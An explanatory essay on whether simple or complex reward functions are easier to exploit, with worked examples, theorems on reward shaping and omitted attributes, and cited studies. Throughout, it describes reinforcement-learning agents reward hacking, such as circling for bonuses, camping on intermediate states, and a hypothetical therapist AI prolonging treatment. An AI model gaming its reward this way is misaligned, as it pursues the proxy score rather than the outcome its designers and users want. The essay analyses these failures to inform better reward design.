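# Are Simple Reward Functions Easier or Harder to Exploit than Complex Ones?

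## What "simple", "complex" and "exploitable" mean for a reward function

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what a system does in a given situation. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, collects these numbers and shifts its behaviour toward whatever earns a higher total. Engineers use this method to train simulated cars, robots and language models. They seldom have a rule that scores behaviour exactly as they value it, so they train on a stand-in. Sometimes the program scores well on the stand-in but does the job badly, which researchers call reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

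Designers disagree about whether simple or complex reward functions are more exploitable, partly because they use the words differently. "Simple" has at least five meanings in the debate and "exploitable" has at least three, and a claim that holds for one combination of meanings can fail for another.

### How a reward function scores behaviour

A state is the situation a system is in. For a car, this is its position and speed and those of the vehicles around it. An action is what the system does next, such as braking. A policy is the rule by which the system chooses an action in each state, possibly at random. The reward function assigns a number, the reward, to each step. The return is the sum of these rewards, usually with later ones counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step ahead is multiplied by 0.9 and a reward two steps ahead by 0.81. The value of a policy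 is its average return.

There is another way to write the value, and the theory of reward hacking leans on it heavily. Let $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the visit count of policy $\pi$: how often, with discounting, it takes action $a$ in state $s$. Then

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a).$$

To calculate a policy's value, multiply the reward for each action in each state by how often the policy takes that action there, then add up the results. The value is therefore linear in these visit counts.

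Suppose a car drives for three seconds, with clear road in the first and third seconds and a pedestrian near the kerb in the second. A fast policy holds full speed throughout, and a careful one slows for the pedestrian. The car earns reward only for progress, with 10 points for a second at full speed and 4 for a second at the slower speed. Under both policies, the visit count is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 for driving at full speed on clear road and 0.9 for passing the pedestrian. The fast policy is worth 1.81 × 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 27.1, and the careful one is worth 1.81 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 21.7.

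*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress to the destination as one of eight things that may matter in driving, along with time spent, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside. Suppose the car's reward has a term for each, and passing the pedestrian at full speed now subtracts 20 points while nothing else in the example changes. The careful policy is still worth 21.7, but the fast one drops to 18.1 + 0.9 × (10 − 20) = 9.1, so the careful policy now scores higher.

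The true reward would score behaviour exactly as the designer values it, and the proxy reward is the function used in training. If the eight-term function were the true reward, rewarding progress alone would be a proxy that ranks these two policies in the wrong order. In practice, the eight-term function would also be a proxy. Knox and colleagues note that the right weights differ between vehicles, regions and the people with a stake in the drive, and they found no research on how to measure whether a function fits those people's interests.

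The same vocabulary applies to language models, where the state is a prompt and the action is a reply. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the proxies used for these models, including reward models and verifiers. A reward model is a neural network that learns from human or machine judgements to output a score. A verifier is a program or model that checks whether an answer meets a stated condition, such as code passing its tests.

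### Five meanings of "simple"

"Simple" usually means that a reward has few terms, where a term is one separately written component. A reward for progress alone is simple in this sense, while the eight-item list is not. Published driving rewards can have many terms. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists, among others, bonuses for each collision-free step, penalties for near misses with pedestrians, rewards for a safe time gap behind the car ahead, and penalties for jittery steering.

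Counting terms is less clear-cut than it sounds, though. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, train a driving policy on what they present as a single main term, route completion. Their formula is

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod p_t - T.$$

Here $RC_t$ is the share of the route the car covers in that step. Each factor $p_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the reward while the car breaks a soft rule such as the speed limit. $T$ is a penalty at the end of the drive for a collision or running a red light, and any major infraction also ends the drive. Counting every penalty factor gives a fairly long list, but there is only one source of positive reward. The rival designs that Jaeger and colleagues criticise add up separate rewards for speed, position and orientation, so the two kinds of design differ partly in how they combine their terms.

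"Simple" can also mean that the function is small, as in a short program or one with few adjustable parameters. When a neural network supplies the reward, the number of terms no longer indicates the function's size. A reward model for a language model outputs one number, which looks like a single term, but it computes that number with a very large network that has no hand-written terms.

A reward can be simple because it draws few distinctions between outcomes. This idea is central to Wang and colleagues' account of reward hacking. They argue that training pipelines compress rich human aims into scores and so give different behaviours the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument may score the same. Skalse and colleagues likewise distinguish leaving terms out of a reward from overlooking fine differences between outcomes. A designer could keep all eight driving terms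 but mark each one pass or fail, and a gentle stop would then get the same score as a stop just short of painful.

Feedback is sparse when the system gets a score only for the result. It can be sparse even with many terms, as with a report card that gives eight marks at the end of the trip, or dense with only one, as with the progress-only car, which earns reward every second. Sparse rewards can be hard to learn from, because a program that rarely reaches the goal rarely receives a reward. Designers often respond with reward shaping, which means adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes an explicit trade-off between informativeness and sparseness, and counts ease of debugging among the attractions of sparse, structured rewards.

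Ease of debugging fits the last meaning better, that a person can read the reward and see why a state got its score. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, say that rewards inferred from human feedback usually lack any structure a person could inspect, which makes it hard to judge whether they match what people want. They instead learn the reward as a tree of tests on the state. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) applies the same idea to visual tasks and offers evidence that such trees can help identify a misaligned reward. A reader can trace one score through a tree even if it has many branches, so a readable function need not be small.

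| Reward | Few terms | Small function | Few distinctions | Sparse | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning a game of chess | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Metres of progress, every second | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Eight driving terms, marked pass or fail after the trip | No | Fairly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A reward model's score for a whole reply | No written terms | No | No | Yes | No |

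Chess meets every criterion for simplicity, yet nobody can write down the best way to play. Someone can understand a reward rule without being able to predict which behaviour will score highest under it, so the claim that simple rewards have foreseeable results needs a separate argument.

### Omission errors and term errors

An omission error occurs when a proxy departs from the true reward because it has no term for something that matters. Knox and colleagues, following earlier work, observe that leaving an attribute out expresses indifference to it. They give the example of a car that is rewarded for progress, with no term for the passengers' experience. Such a car may learn to accelerate hard and jerk about. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites nine publications on driving whose reward functions leave out comfort, and judges that the learned policies are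 worse as a result.

Comfort is also hard to include because, according to the same review, no existing standard for it suits a driving reward. The prevailing industry standard measures vibration in the passenger's spine and depends on age, height and length of exposure, so it is of little use for a car that sometimes travels empty. Two of the publications covered penalise hard braking instead, but according to the review this may conflict with safety, since a hard stop is sometimes the right choice. A designer who fixes an omission this way risks a term error, in which the added term measures the wrong thing, carries the wrong weight, or rewards a means as if it were the end.

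*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) deliberately builds faulty proxies, several of which have term errors. One rewards a traffic controller for average speed when it should cut average commute time, which is a fault of measurement. Another penalises acceleration too lightly, which is a fault of weight. The paper also describes a city that monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. This case is borderline because the highway term covers too small an area, but one could equally say that the local streets have no term.

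A reward function can give an outcome the wrong weight even when each number in it is reasonable. Knox and colleagues point to a reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Both penalties apply to a dented bumper, so the same damage counts twice. Deleting either one would leave something out, because the collision penalty also covers harm to people and the repair penalty also covers ordinary wear.

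Designers of driving rewards often treat means as ends. For example, they have rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane or penalised them for changing lanes. Staying centred and keeping to one lane are usually good habits, but Knox and colleagues note that a penalty on lane changes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly a system can do under a wrong proxy reward, using an environment with three states. The system spends most of its time in the common state, where the reward is 0. To reach the goal state, which gives a large reward $M$, it must pass through an intermediate state with a reward of −1. After reaching the goal, it returns to the common state for a long wait. Suppose $M$ is 100 and a full round takes about 1,000 steps, so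 that going round earns roughly 0.1 per step. Now suppose the proxy wrongly gives 5 at the intermediate state, a twentieth of the reward for the goal. A system that stays there forever earns 5 per step on the proxy but −1 per step on the true reward, which is the lowest any policy can get.

Such an error can also be learned from data. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream for her health, an assistant that infers that she likes vegetables has mistaken a means for an end. Marklund and colleagues show that a common method for learning rewards from human choices makes this mistake when people choose with later benefits in mind.

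### Three meanings of "exploitable"

An exploit raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward or leaving it unchanged. In the weakest sense, a reward function is exploitable if some exploit exists among the available policies. Skalse and colleagues use a definition of this kind, calling two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite order. A single reversal is enough, even between policies that training would never produce. They concede that this standard is arguably too strict. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change but left the plates dirty would count as a reversal, though nobody expects a robot to learn to do that while being trained to wash dishes.

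A stronger claim concerns the optimum of the proxy, meaning a policy that no available policy beats on that reward. The claim is that this policy is bad, and "bad" needs a yardstick. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs, on their definition, when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does:

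$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R).$$

The test is practical, because a designer whose trained policy does worse than the base policy might do better to skip the training and use the base policy. In the three-second drive, if people slow for the pedestrian, the base policy earns 21.7 on the eight-term reward and the fast policy earns only 9.1, so the progress-only car falls short of it. A car that drove better than people, but worse than its designer hoped, would still beat the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the test for the policy that maximizes the proxy and describes it as less strict than the definition of Skalse and colleagues. The test also applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under the base policy, which rules out targets no sensible designer would pick.

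Engineers, however, mostly care whether training finds a harmful exploit in practice. Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine faulty proxies in four simulated settings, and the true reward fell with only five of them. One of those five proxies rewarded average speed as cars merged onto a highway. Policies with small networks merged and slowed the traffic a little. Policies with larger networks held their car on the ramp, which kept the more numerous highway cars moving fast but left that car's passengers stuck. The reward function was the same in both cases, so whether it was exploitable in this sense depended on the size of the network.

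Training can also settle, at least for a while, on an exploit that is not the optimum. Jaeger and colleagues saw cars learn to wait at green lights under an older reward with many terms, though in many runs the cars later stopped doing this. So a proof that exploits exist does not show that a given run will go wrong, and a run that goes well is only weak evidence that the optimum is harmless.

### The two positions

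Defenders of simple rewards believe that each added term is one more thing an agent can exploit during training, and Jaeger and colleagues hold this view about driving rewards. Defenders also believe that people can predict what behavior would maximize a reward with few terms.

Defenders of complex rewards argue that training will sacrifice whatever the reward leaves out, so a reward with few terms leaves most of what people care about unprotected. Skalse and colleagues similarly conclude from their theorems that reward functions must encode broad human values "or risk being hacked", though they suspect that encoding those values may be intractable.

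## The case for simple rewards: each added term is another thing to exploit

The best-known advice in favour of simple rewards comes from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. In a passage that Marklund and colleagues quote, they write that the reward signal "is not the place" for a designer's knowledge of how to do the job. The reward should express what the designer wants, and hints about method belong elsewhere, such as in the policy the system starts from.

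In their chess example, a program should earn reward for winning, and none for taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board. A designer might add a few points for each because strong players do both, but a program that earns points for captures may find a way to take its opponent's pieces and still lose the game. Captures matter only because they tend to lead to wins, and a program that plays millions of games has many chances to find positions where they don't.

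Defenders of simple rewards generalise from cases like this. If the only reward is for winning, the program can raise its total only by winning. Each added term gives the program another way to raise the total, and the designer has to make sure that it also serves the goal. For instance, the cars that Jaeger and colleagues saw waiting at green lights were training on a reward with many terms.

### How a bonus creates a loop

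Suppose a car in a racing game comes to a fork. One branch crosses the finish line on the next step, which earns 10 points and ends the race. The other passes a checkpoint on the next step, which earns 1 point, and leads back round to the fork, so that a car can pass the checkpoint every four steps. The designer added the checkpoint to encourage cars to follow the track. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling for ever is worth

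$$1+0.99^4+0.99^8+\dots=\frac{1}{1-0.99^4}\approx 25.4.$$

Finishing is worth 10 and continuing to lap is worth 25.4, so the best policy under this reward never finishes. Finishing after a few laps doesn't help either, because the car faces the same choice each time it returns to the fork.

The designer could shrink the checkpoint bonus. Finishing becomes the better choice once the bonus falls below about 0.39 points, but that limit depends on the length of the loop and the discount factor, which have little to do with how useful the checkpoint is. If the discount factor rises to 0.999, circling is worth about 250 times the bonus, and the limit drops to 0.04. Making the system more far-sighted is usually an improvement, but it can make a harmless bonus harmful even if the reward function stays the same.

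In an early example, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated bicycle rider to balance and reach a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*). They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The rider learned to circle near its starting point, at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

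### The bonus that leaves the ranking alone

The bicycle's reward had an obvious repair, which was to charge the rider for moving away as much as it earned for moving closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. The designer first picks a potential $\Phi$, a function that assigns a number to each state, much as a map assigns a height to each point. When the system moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the usual reward plus

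$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Researchers call this potential-based shaping.

To see what these bonuses do to a policy's value, add them up along any path, discounting as usual:

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big)+\gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big)+\dots=-\Phi(s_0).$$

The first bracket contains $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so they cancel, as do the terms for $\Phi(s_2)$ and every later state. If the potential is bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, the last uncancelled term shrinks to zero, and only the potential of the starting state remains. All policies start from the same state, so the bonuses shift their values by the same amount and don't change their ranking.

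If the checkpoint from the earlier example has a potential of 1 and everywhere else has 0, reaching it earns 0.99. Leaving it subtracts 1, but this happens one step later, so the loss is discounted to 0.99. Circling therefore earns nothing, and the car finishes.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the theorem, shows the cancellation in a small version of the bicycle problem. There are four positions in a row, with the goal after the last. Each step between positions loses 1 point, the final step to the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 points for every step forward between positions, a step forward earns 2 while a step back still loses 1, so the bicycle can rock back and forth between two positions forever and gain 1 point per round trip. If the bonus instead comes from giving the four positions potentials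 of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still earns 2, but a step back loses 4. A round trip then loses 2 points, the same as with no bonus. Every route from the first position to the goal, direct or wandering, earns the same 9 extra points.

Klassen also points out that the shift in value applies to every policy, not only the best one, so a policy that is close to optimal on the shaped reward is equally close on the original. This is useful in practice because training seldom reaches the exact optimum.

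The other half of the theorem gives more support to defenders of simple rewards. Ng and colleagues proved that, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, adding a potential-based bonus is the only change of this kind that is safe in every environment. Any other added reward may lead to worse policies unless the designer knows more about how the environment works. Leaving discounting aside, this is because any other bonus gives different totals for two routes between the same two states. If the worse route collects more, the bonus can make the agent choose it. Ng and colleagues traced several known bugs in shaped rewards to bonuses of this kind.

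So a designer who adds an ordinary bonus needs to know that the environment contains no route on which the bonus does harm. People often train systems by trial and error because they lack that sort of knowledge. Still, the theorem covers the worst case. It proves that a given bonus will do harm in some environment, but not how likely a particular racetrack or road network is to be one where that happens.

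### Why a small reward for a means can dominate

Even a small bonus can do a lot of damage. In the three-state environment that Marklund and colleagues studied, a proxy reward of 5 at the intermediate state was enough to keep the system there forever when the goal reward $M$ was 100 and visits to the goal were about 1,000 steps apart.

A much smaller reward would have done it. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance of leaving the common state at each step when the system tries to. If the proxy is right about the other two states, staying at the intermediate state beats going round whenever the proxy reward there exceeds

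$$\frac{\varepsilon M}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.001, this comes to about 0.1, a thousandth of the reward for the goal. The system can collect 0.1 on every step but 100 only once in a thousand steps, so the bonus should be compared with the goal's reward averaged over all the steps in the round. A designer who compares 0.1 directly with 100 would probably call the bonus negligible.

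One hopeful view is that rewarding promising states will simply lead a system to do the task as a person would. Marklund and colleagues tested this with a proxy that mixes the true reward $r$ with the value $V_*$, meaning the future reward a state leads to under the best policy, measured against the average. Up to a change of scale, the proxy is

$$\hat r=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta\,V_*.$$

They proved that for any fixed $\beta$ above zero, the best policy on the proxy earns the lowest possible true reward, −1 per step, if $M$ is large enough and the wait in the common state is long enough. In the example with 100 points and 1,000 steps, the intermediate state is one step from the goal, so its value is almost the same as the goal's, about 99 points above the common state. Adding 2 per cent of that value, about 2 points, to the true reward of −1 gives a proxy reward of about 1, which is ten times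 the minimum needed to keep the system in the intermediate state.

The problem is that the designer rewards the system for being in a better state, which can give it a reason to stop there. The same values would do no harm as a potential, because the system would then be rewarded for moving to a better state, which can help it make progress. It would gain nothing by staying at the intermediate state, since its potential would not change. Klassen notes that the optimal value function would make an excellent potential, and that a learner guided by it would have an easy task.

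Marklund and colleagues name two features that make an environment vulnerable. The system can only rarely reach states with high true reward, and it can return without limit to states that lead towards them but earn less than average themselves. They find both features in other researchers' Atari experiments, which trained agents on reward functions learned from data. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must use a ladder to get a key, and completing the level ends the game. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In *Private Eye*, an agent moved left and right beneath a window where a suspect was hiding, collecting proxy reward without making the arrest.

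Marklund and colleagues also imagine an automated therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins by asking the patient to resist a compulsion for about a minute, then for longer. A proxy that rewards each short success would favour a therapist that kept asking for one more minute and never cured anyone, since a cured patient stops coming. A provider that noticed this would patch the reward, but they warn that the system might then optimise for another intermediate step, which would need another patch.

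The proof applies only to the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues say their exact definition of a mixed-up reward is probably too strict for real settings. The Atari cases fit the pattern by informal comparison. They make it plausible that the problem is common, but nobody has yet proved a general version.

The argument also concerns what each term rewards, and only indirectly how many terms there are. A reward with the single term "stay in the centre of the lane" treats a means as an end, and a parked car could earn it for ever. The Atari rewards had no list of hand-written terms. Conversely, a reward with eight terms could follow Sutton and Barto's rule if the designer valued all eight things for their own sake. Defenders of simple rewards can answer that most terms in a long list are there to speed up learning, and that a designer who refuses to reward means will usually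 end up with a short list. That is plausible for games, which have one clear goal, but less obvious for driving.

### The number of trade-offs

A further argument applies even when every term stands for something the designer really wants. In a reward that adds up its terms, each term has a weight, and the weights fix how much of one thing the system will give up for another. With $k$ terms, the designer has to choose $k-1$ relative weights. The last one is free, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. But every pair of terms has its own rate of exchange, and there are

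$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

pairs. Two terms need one relative weight and create one trade-off. Eight terms need 7 relative weights and create 28 trade-offs.

The designer can therefore set 7 rates with care and never look at the other 21, which follow from them. Suppose a designer decides that avoiding one collision is worth giving up 1,000 kilometres of progress, and that one kilometre is worth five hard stops. Each judgement might seem reasonable alone, but together they imply that the car should accept a collision to avoid 5,001 hard stops, which the designer may never have considered and might well reject.

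A mistake in one weight likewise affects every exchange rate that involves it. If the weight on hard stops in an eight-term reward is ten times too low, all seven of its exchange rates are wrong by a factor of ten. A ninth term would add one more weight to choose and eight more exchange rates to check. A system in training tries many combinations of behaviour, and it tends to move towards those where a wrong exchange rate lets it gain a lot of reward on one term while losing little on another.

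Each term also needs its own measurement and its own code, either of which may be faulty. Suppose each term has a 5 per cent chance of containing a fault that a system can exploit. If the faults are independent, a reward with eight terms has a chance of $1-0.95^8$, or about 34 per cent, of containing at least one. This is only a rough guide. Some faults do little damage, and one term may limit the harm from a fault in another, so a reward with more terms can contain more faults and still produce better behaviour.

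Counting trade-offs gives only limited support to the case for simple rewards. A designer who deletes the comfort term has in effect set its weight to zero. If passengers care about comfort, the trade-off between comfort and speed still exists, and the shorter reward settles it entirely in favour of speed. A reward with fewer terms is easier to check, but the remaining exchange rates between terms are not necessarily better.

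### Why designers add terms anyway

The main objection to the case for simple rewards is that a system may be unable to learn from one. Suppose a robot has to make 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, and gets a reward only at the end. A robot that chooses at random will succeed about once in a million attempts. Every other attempt scores zero, so the robot learns nothing from it. The behavior that maximizes this reward may be exactly what the designer wants, but the robot may never get near it.

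Reddy and colleagues (2016) trained a simulated glider to soar on rising air. They first rewarded it at the end of each flight for the altitude gained, with a large penalty for touching the ground. This reward is close to a pure statement of the goal, but it failed for flights of realistic length. The glider learned best when it received a reward every second that combined the speed of the rising air with the change in that speed. Rising air is a means of gaining height, so on a strict reading this successful reward broke the textbook rule against rewarding means.

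But they may have broken it less badly than it seems. A glider's climb each second is roughly the speed of the rising air minus the glider's own sink rate, so a reward for rising air comes close to rewarding altitude as the glider gains it. The changes in air speed largely cancel when summed over a flight, as potential differences do. The bonus probably worked at least partly because it could not diverge far from the goal.

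Defenders of simple rewards can say that potential-based shaping gives designers the frequent feedback they need without changing the ranking. For several standard learning algorithms, it affects every update exactly as if the learner had started with the potential as its estimate of how good each state is. That fits Sutton and Barto's rule, since the hint goes into the starting point and the goal stays the same. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023), which studies a simulated humanoid robot learning to run, describes the appeal similarly: engineers could state the task in a simple reward and use the potential to speed up learning.

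The same work reports, however, that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on direct bonuses without this guarantee, and that earlier studies of potentials mostly used grid worlds or other small problems. One difficulty is finding a good potential. In Klassen's grid world, each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes the intended way about 80 per cent of the time. Dividing the remaining distance by 0.8 gives a rough estimate of the steps left, and the negative of that estimate is a sensible potential. Few people could write down a similar estimate for a walking humanoid robot. A poor potential does not change the optimum, but it can lead the system to explore in the wrong places, and training may then stop well short of that optimum. A limited learner may therefore do better with a bonus that changes the goal slightly than with one that preserves it exactly.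 Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge this, and mention that biologists explain inborn desires for food and play in a similar way, since both are only indirectly related to reproductive success.

A deeper restriction is that the theorem guarantees only that potential-based shaping preserves the original reward's ranking of policies, whether that ranking is good or bad. In the three-second drive past a pedestrian, the reward for progress alone ranked the fast policy first, and adding any potential-based term would have left it first. The penalty of 20 points for passing the pedestrian at full speed reversed the order, which it could do only because it was not potential-based. That penalty is unsafe by the theorem's standard, yet the designer added it to change which policy ranked first.

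## The case for complex rewards: what is left out gets sacrificed

The progress-only reward in the three-second drive is an example of a general problem that the computer scientist Stuart Russell described in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system can change, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. Russell compared this to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, where "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

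Defenders of complex rewards start from here, and their obvious remedy is to write a term for everything that matters.

Russell's remark leaves open why the other variables should go to extremes, since a system has no reason to change a variable that doesn't affect its reward. They go to extremes when the system can get more reward by sacrificing them. Braking later saves a car a fraction of a second but jolts its passengers, so a car rewarded only for progress will brake later and later as long as doing so increases its reward. Leaving out a variable that doesn't compete with progress, such as the radio's volume, does no harm.

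Two forum posts dispute how general the pattern is. *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* accepts that extremes are likely when a system maximises the variables in its objective, but finds this less obvious when those variables need only reach plausible values. A car that has to arrive by six has little reason to save further seconds once it is on time. This exception is narrow, because a car that has to be as certain as possible of arriving by six is maximising again. *AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that extremes are likely only if the system knows its environment perfectly. That may hold for a system that plans ahead under uncertainty, but it seems weaker for one trained in a simulator, where it can try extreme behaviour thousands of times without harm and keep whatever scores well.

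### Values without a short description

If the reward needs a term for everything that matters, its length depends on how many things matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whose papers include *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), holds that human values have no short description. *Complexity of value*, an entry in Arbital's online reference on AI alignment, states this thesis in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. The thesis implies that a program that acted well without consulting people further would have to contain a large amount of data about what people want.

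Arbital begins with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. Someone might shorten the list by saying that people want freedom because it makes them happy. A weak system that maximised happiness might give people a little more freedom. A powerful one would look for whatever produced the most happiness and, according to Arbital, would probably end up with a large number of brains set to maximum happiness and no freedom. If so, the reward function needs a separate term for freedom.

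There is also a counting argument. Almost no strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed even to 990 bytes, so if a full description of human values takes 1,000 bytes, we should not expect a one-line version to exist. This is only suggestive, because it applies to random strings, and evolution and culture did not pick human values at random. Arbital concedes that no single proof rules out every simple proposal. It also allows that a short program might find human values by re-running evolution with an absurd amount of computing, so the thesis is about methods that people could realistically use.

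Arbital adds that value is fragile. A system with 950 of the 1,000 bytes might produce none of the value instead of 95 per cent of it. For example, it might get everything about a good life right except that somebody has to be conscious to live it.

Taken literally, the fragility thesis counts against hand-written rewards of any length. If a list with 95 per cent of the right content can be worthless, going from one term to eight may gain almost nothing. Arbital concludes that nobody can write complex values by hand and that a system will have to learn them from people, though it warns that the data may not settle important distinctions. So the thesis mainly supports complex rewards that are large functions, such as reward models, and gives much less support to longer lists of hand-written terms.

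### A model of incomplete rewards

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out mathematically when leaving something out of a reward function does harm. In its model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world. A state is a list of $L$ numbers, and the person's utility $U(s)$, which serves as the true reward, rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so only states with $C(s)\le 0$ are possible. The constraint function $C(s)$ measures how much a state uses up, and it also rises with every attribute. Each attribute $i$ cannot fall below a floor $b_i$.

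The machine gets a proxy that depends on only $J$ of the $L$ attributes, where $J < L$. It then changes the world gradually until the proxy reaches its maximum, or keeps raising the proxy without limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in Theorem 1 that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. Suppose the machine stopped with a missing attribute still above its floor. It could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would then rise, so the process had not settled. They call this result unsurprising and point out that the final state need not be bad.

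Their example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and limits on users' attention and screen space keep the sum of the attributes' squares at or below 100. Revenue is easy to measure and engagement quality is harder but possible, so the designers put those two in the proxy. As the system optimizes the proxy, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. Utility also eventually falls when the proxy contains any other pair of attributes.

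Suppose, for example, that revenue and engagement quality start at 1 and that diversity and well-being start at 7. This uses the whole budget of 100 and gives a utility of 16. As the system moves resources towards the first two attributes, utility rises to 20 when all four are at 5. It then falls to about 14.1 when the two rewarded attributes reach 7.07 and the others reach 0.

The calculation has to stop at zero because squaring would make a negative attribute use up resources, which the model does not allow. With that floor, the damage is modest. A proxy covering three of the attributes would end at about 17.3, which is better than where the system started.

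### How much an omission can cost

A different constraint lets attributes fall much further. Let utility again be the sum of four attributes, but now require

$$e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}+e^{s_4}\le 4.$$

All four attributes start at 0, and each uses one unit of resource because $e^0=1$. This starting state is also the best possible one. Raising an attribute from 0 to 1 uses about 1.72 more units, while lowering another from 0 to −1 frees only 0.63.

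Suppose each attribute has a floor of −10, and the proxy is the sum of the attributes it covers. Optimizing a three-term proxy drives the fourth attribute to −10. This frees almost the whole unit that the fourth was using, which is split among the other three, raising each to about 0.29. Utility ends near −9.1 (−10 + 0.86). The table gives the results for shorter proxies and for a lower floor.

| Attributes in the proxy | Final value of each one covered | Final utility, floor of −10 | Final utility, floor of −100 |
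|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | −9.1 | −99.1 |
| 2 | 0.69 | −18.6 | −198.6 |
| 1 | 1.39 | −28.6 | −298.6 |

Each added term avoids a large loss at either floor, as defenders of complex rewards would predict. But a reward with three terms and a floor of −100 leads to a far worse outcome than a reward with one term and a floor of −10. As the floor drops, the loss from omitting even one term can grow without limit.

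The general condition, given in Theorem 2, is that for every level of utility, however low, the set of possible states at least that good is compact. This means that pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than the chosen level. If the condition holds, optimizing any proxy with a missing attribute will eventually bring utility down to that level or below, provided a missing attribute's minimum value is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse: if the condition fails, some incomplete proxy can rise as far as possible while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

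The exponential example meets the condition. No attribute can rise above $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, so the other three can never make up for one that keeps falling. The condition would fail if the constraint were instead that the four attributes sum to at most 4. Giving up ten points of comfort would allow ten more points of progress, no matter how much comfort had already been given up. For someone who cares only about the sum, even a proxy with one term would reach the maximum utility of 4. So the loss comes from diminishing returns, because each further gain in a rewarded attribute requires a larger sacrifice elsewhere.

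How much the theorem matters for an actual reward function depends on how bad the things it leaves out can get. A car cannot brake harder than its tyres allow, which limits how uncomfortable the ride can get. Injuries to pedestrians can be much worse than the most uncomfortable ride.

The model also assumes that every attribute competes with the others for resources, which excludes attributes that help one another. A car that crashes stops making progress, so a reward for progress already discourages crashes somewhat. Leaving out a collision penalty may therefore do less damage than the model implies, although a car could still learn to take risks that seldom end in a crash.

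### When a short proxy is safe

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found conditions under which a short proxy does good. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i},$$

which is roughly the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. They then assume an efficient machine, meaning one that lowers a missing attribute only to spend the freed resources on the proxy.

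Theorem 3 concerns a proxy that covers the $J$ attributes with the highest sensitivities in the current state and values them as the person does. Close enough to that state, any efficient change that raises this proxy also raises utility, because it moves resources from attributes where they add less utility to attributes where they add more.

The theorem needs a strict gap between the sensitivities of the covered attributes and the rest. At the start of the exponential example, all four sensitivities equal 1, so the theorem offers no guarantee, and any change would lower utility. Suppose instead that two attributes start with 0.5 units of resource each and the other two with 1.5 units each. The first pair then has a sensitivity of 2 and the second about 0.67. If the proxy covers the first pair, utility rises from −0.58 to 0 as the machine evens out the resources. If the machine keeps drawing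 equally on the two missing attributes, the whole gain is lost once the covered attributes reach 1.5 units each. With a floor of −10, utility still ends near −18.6.

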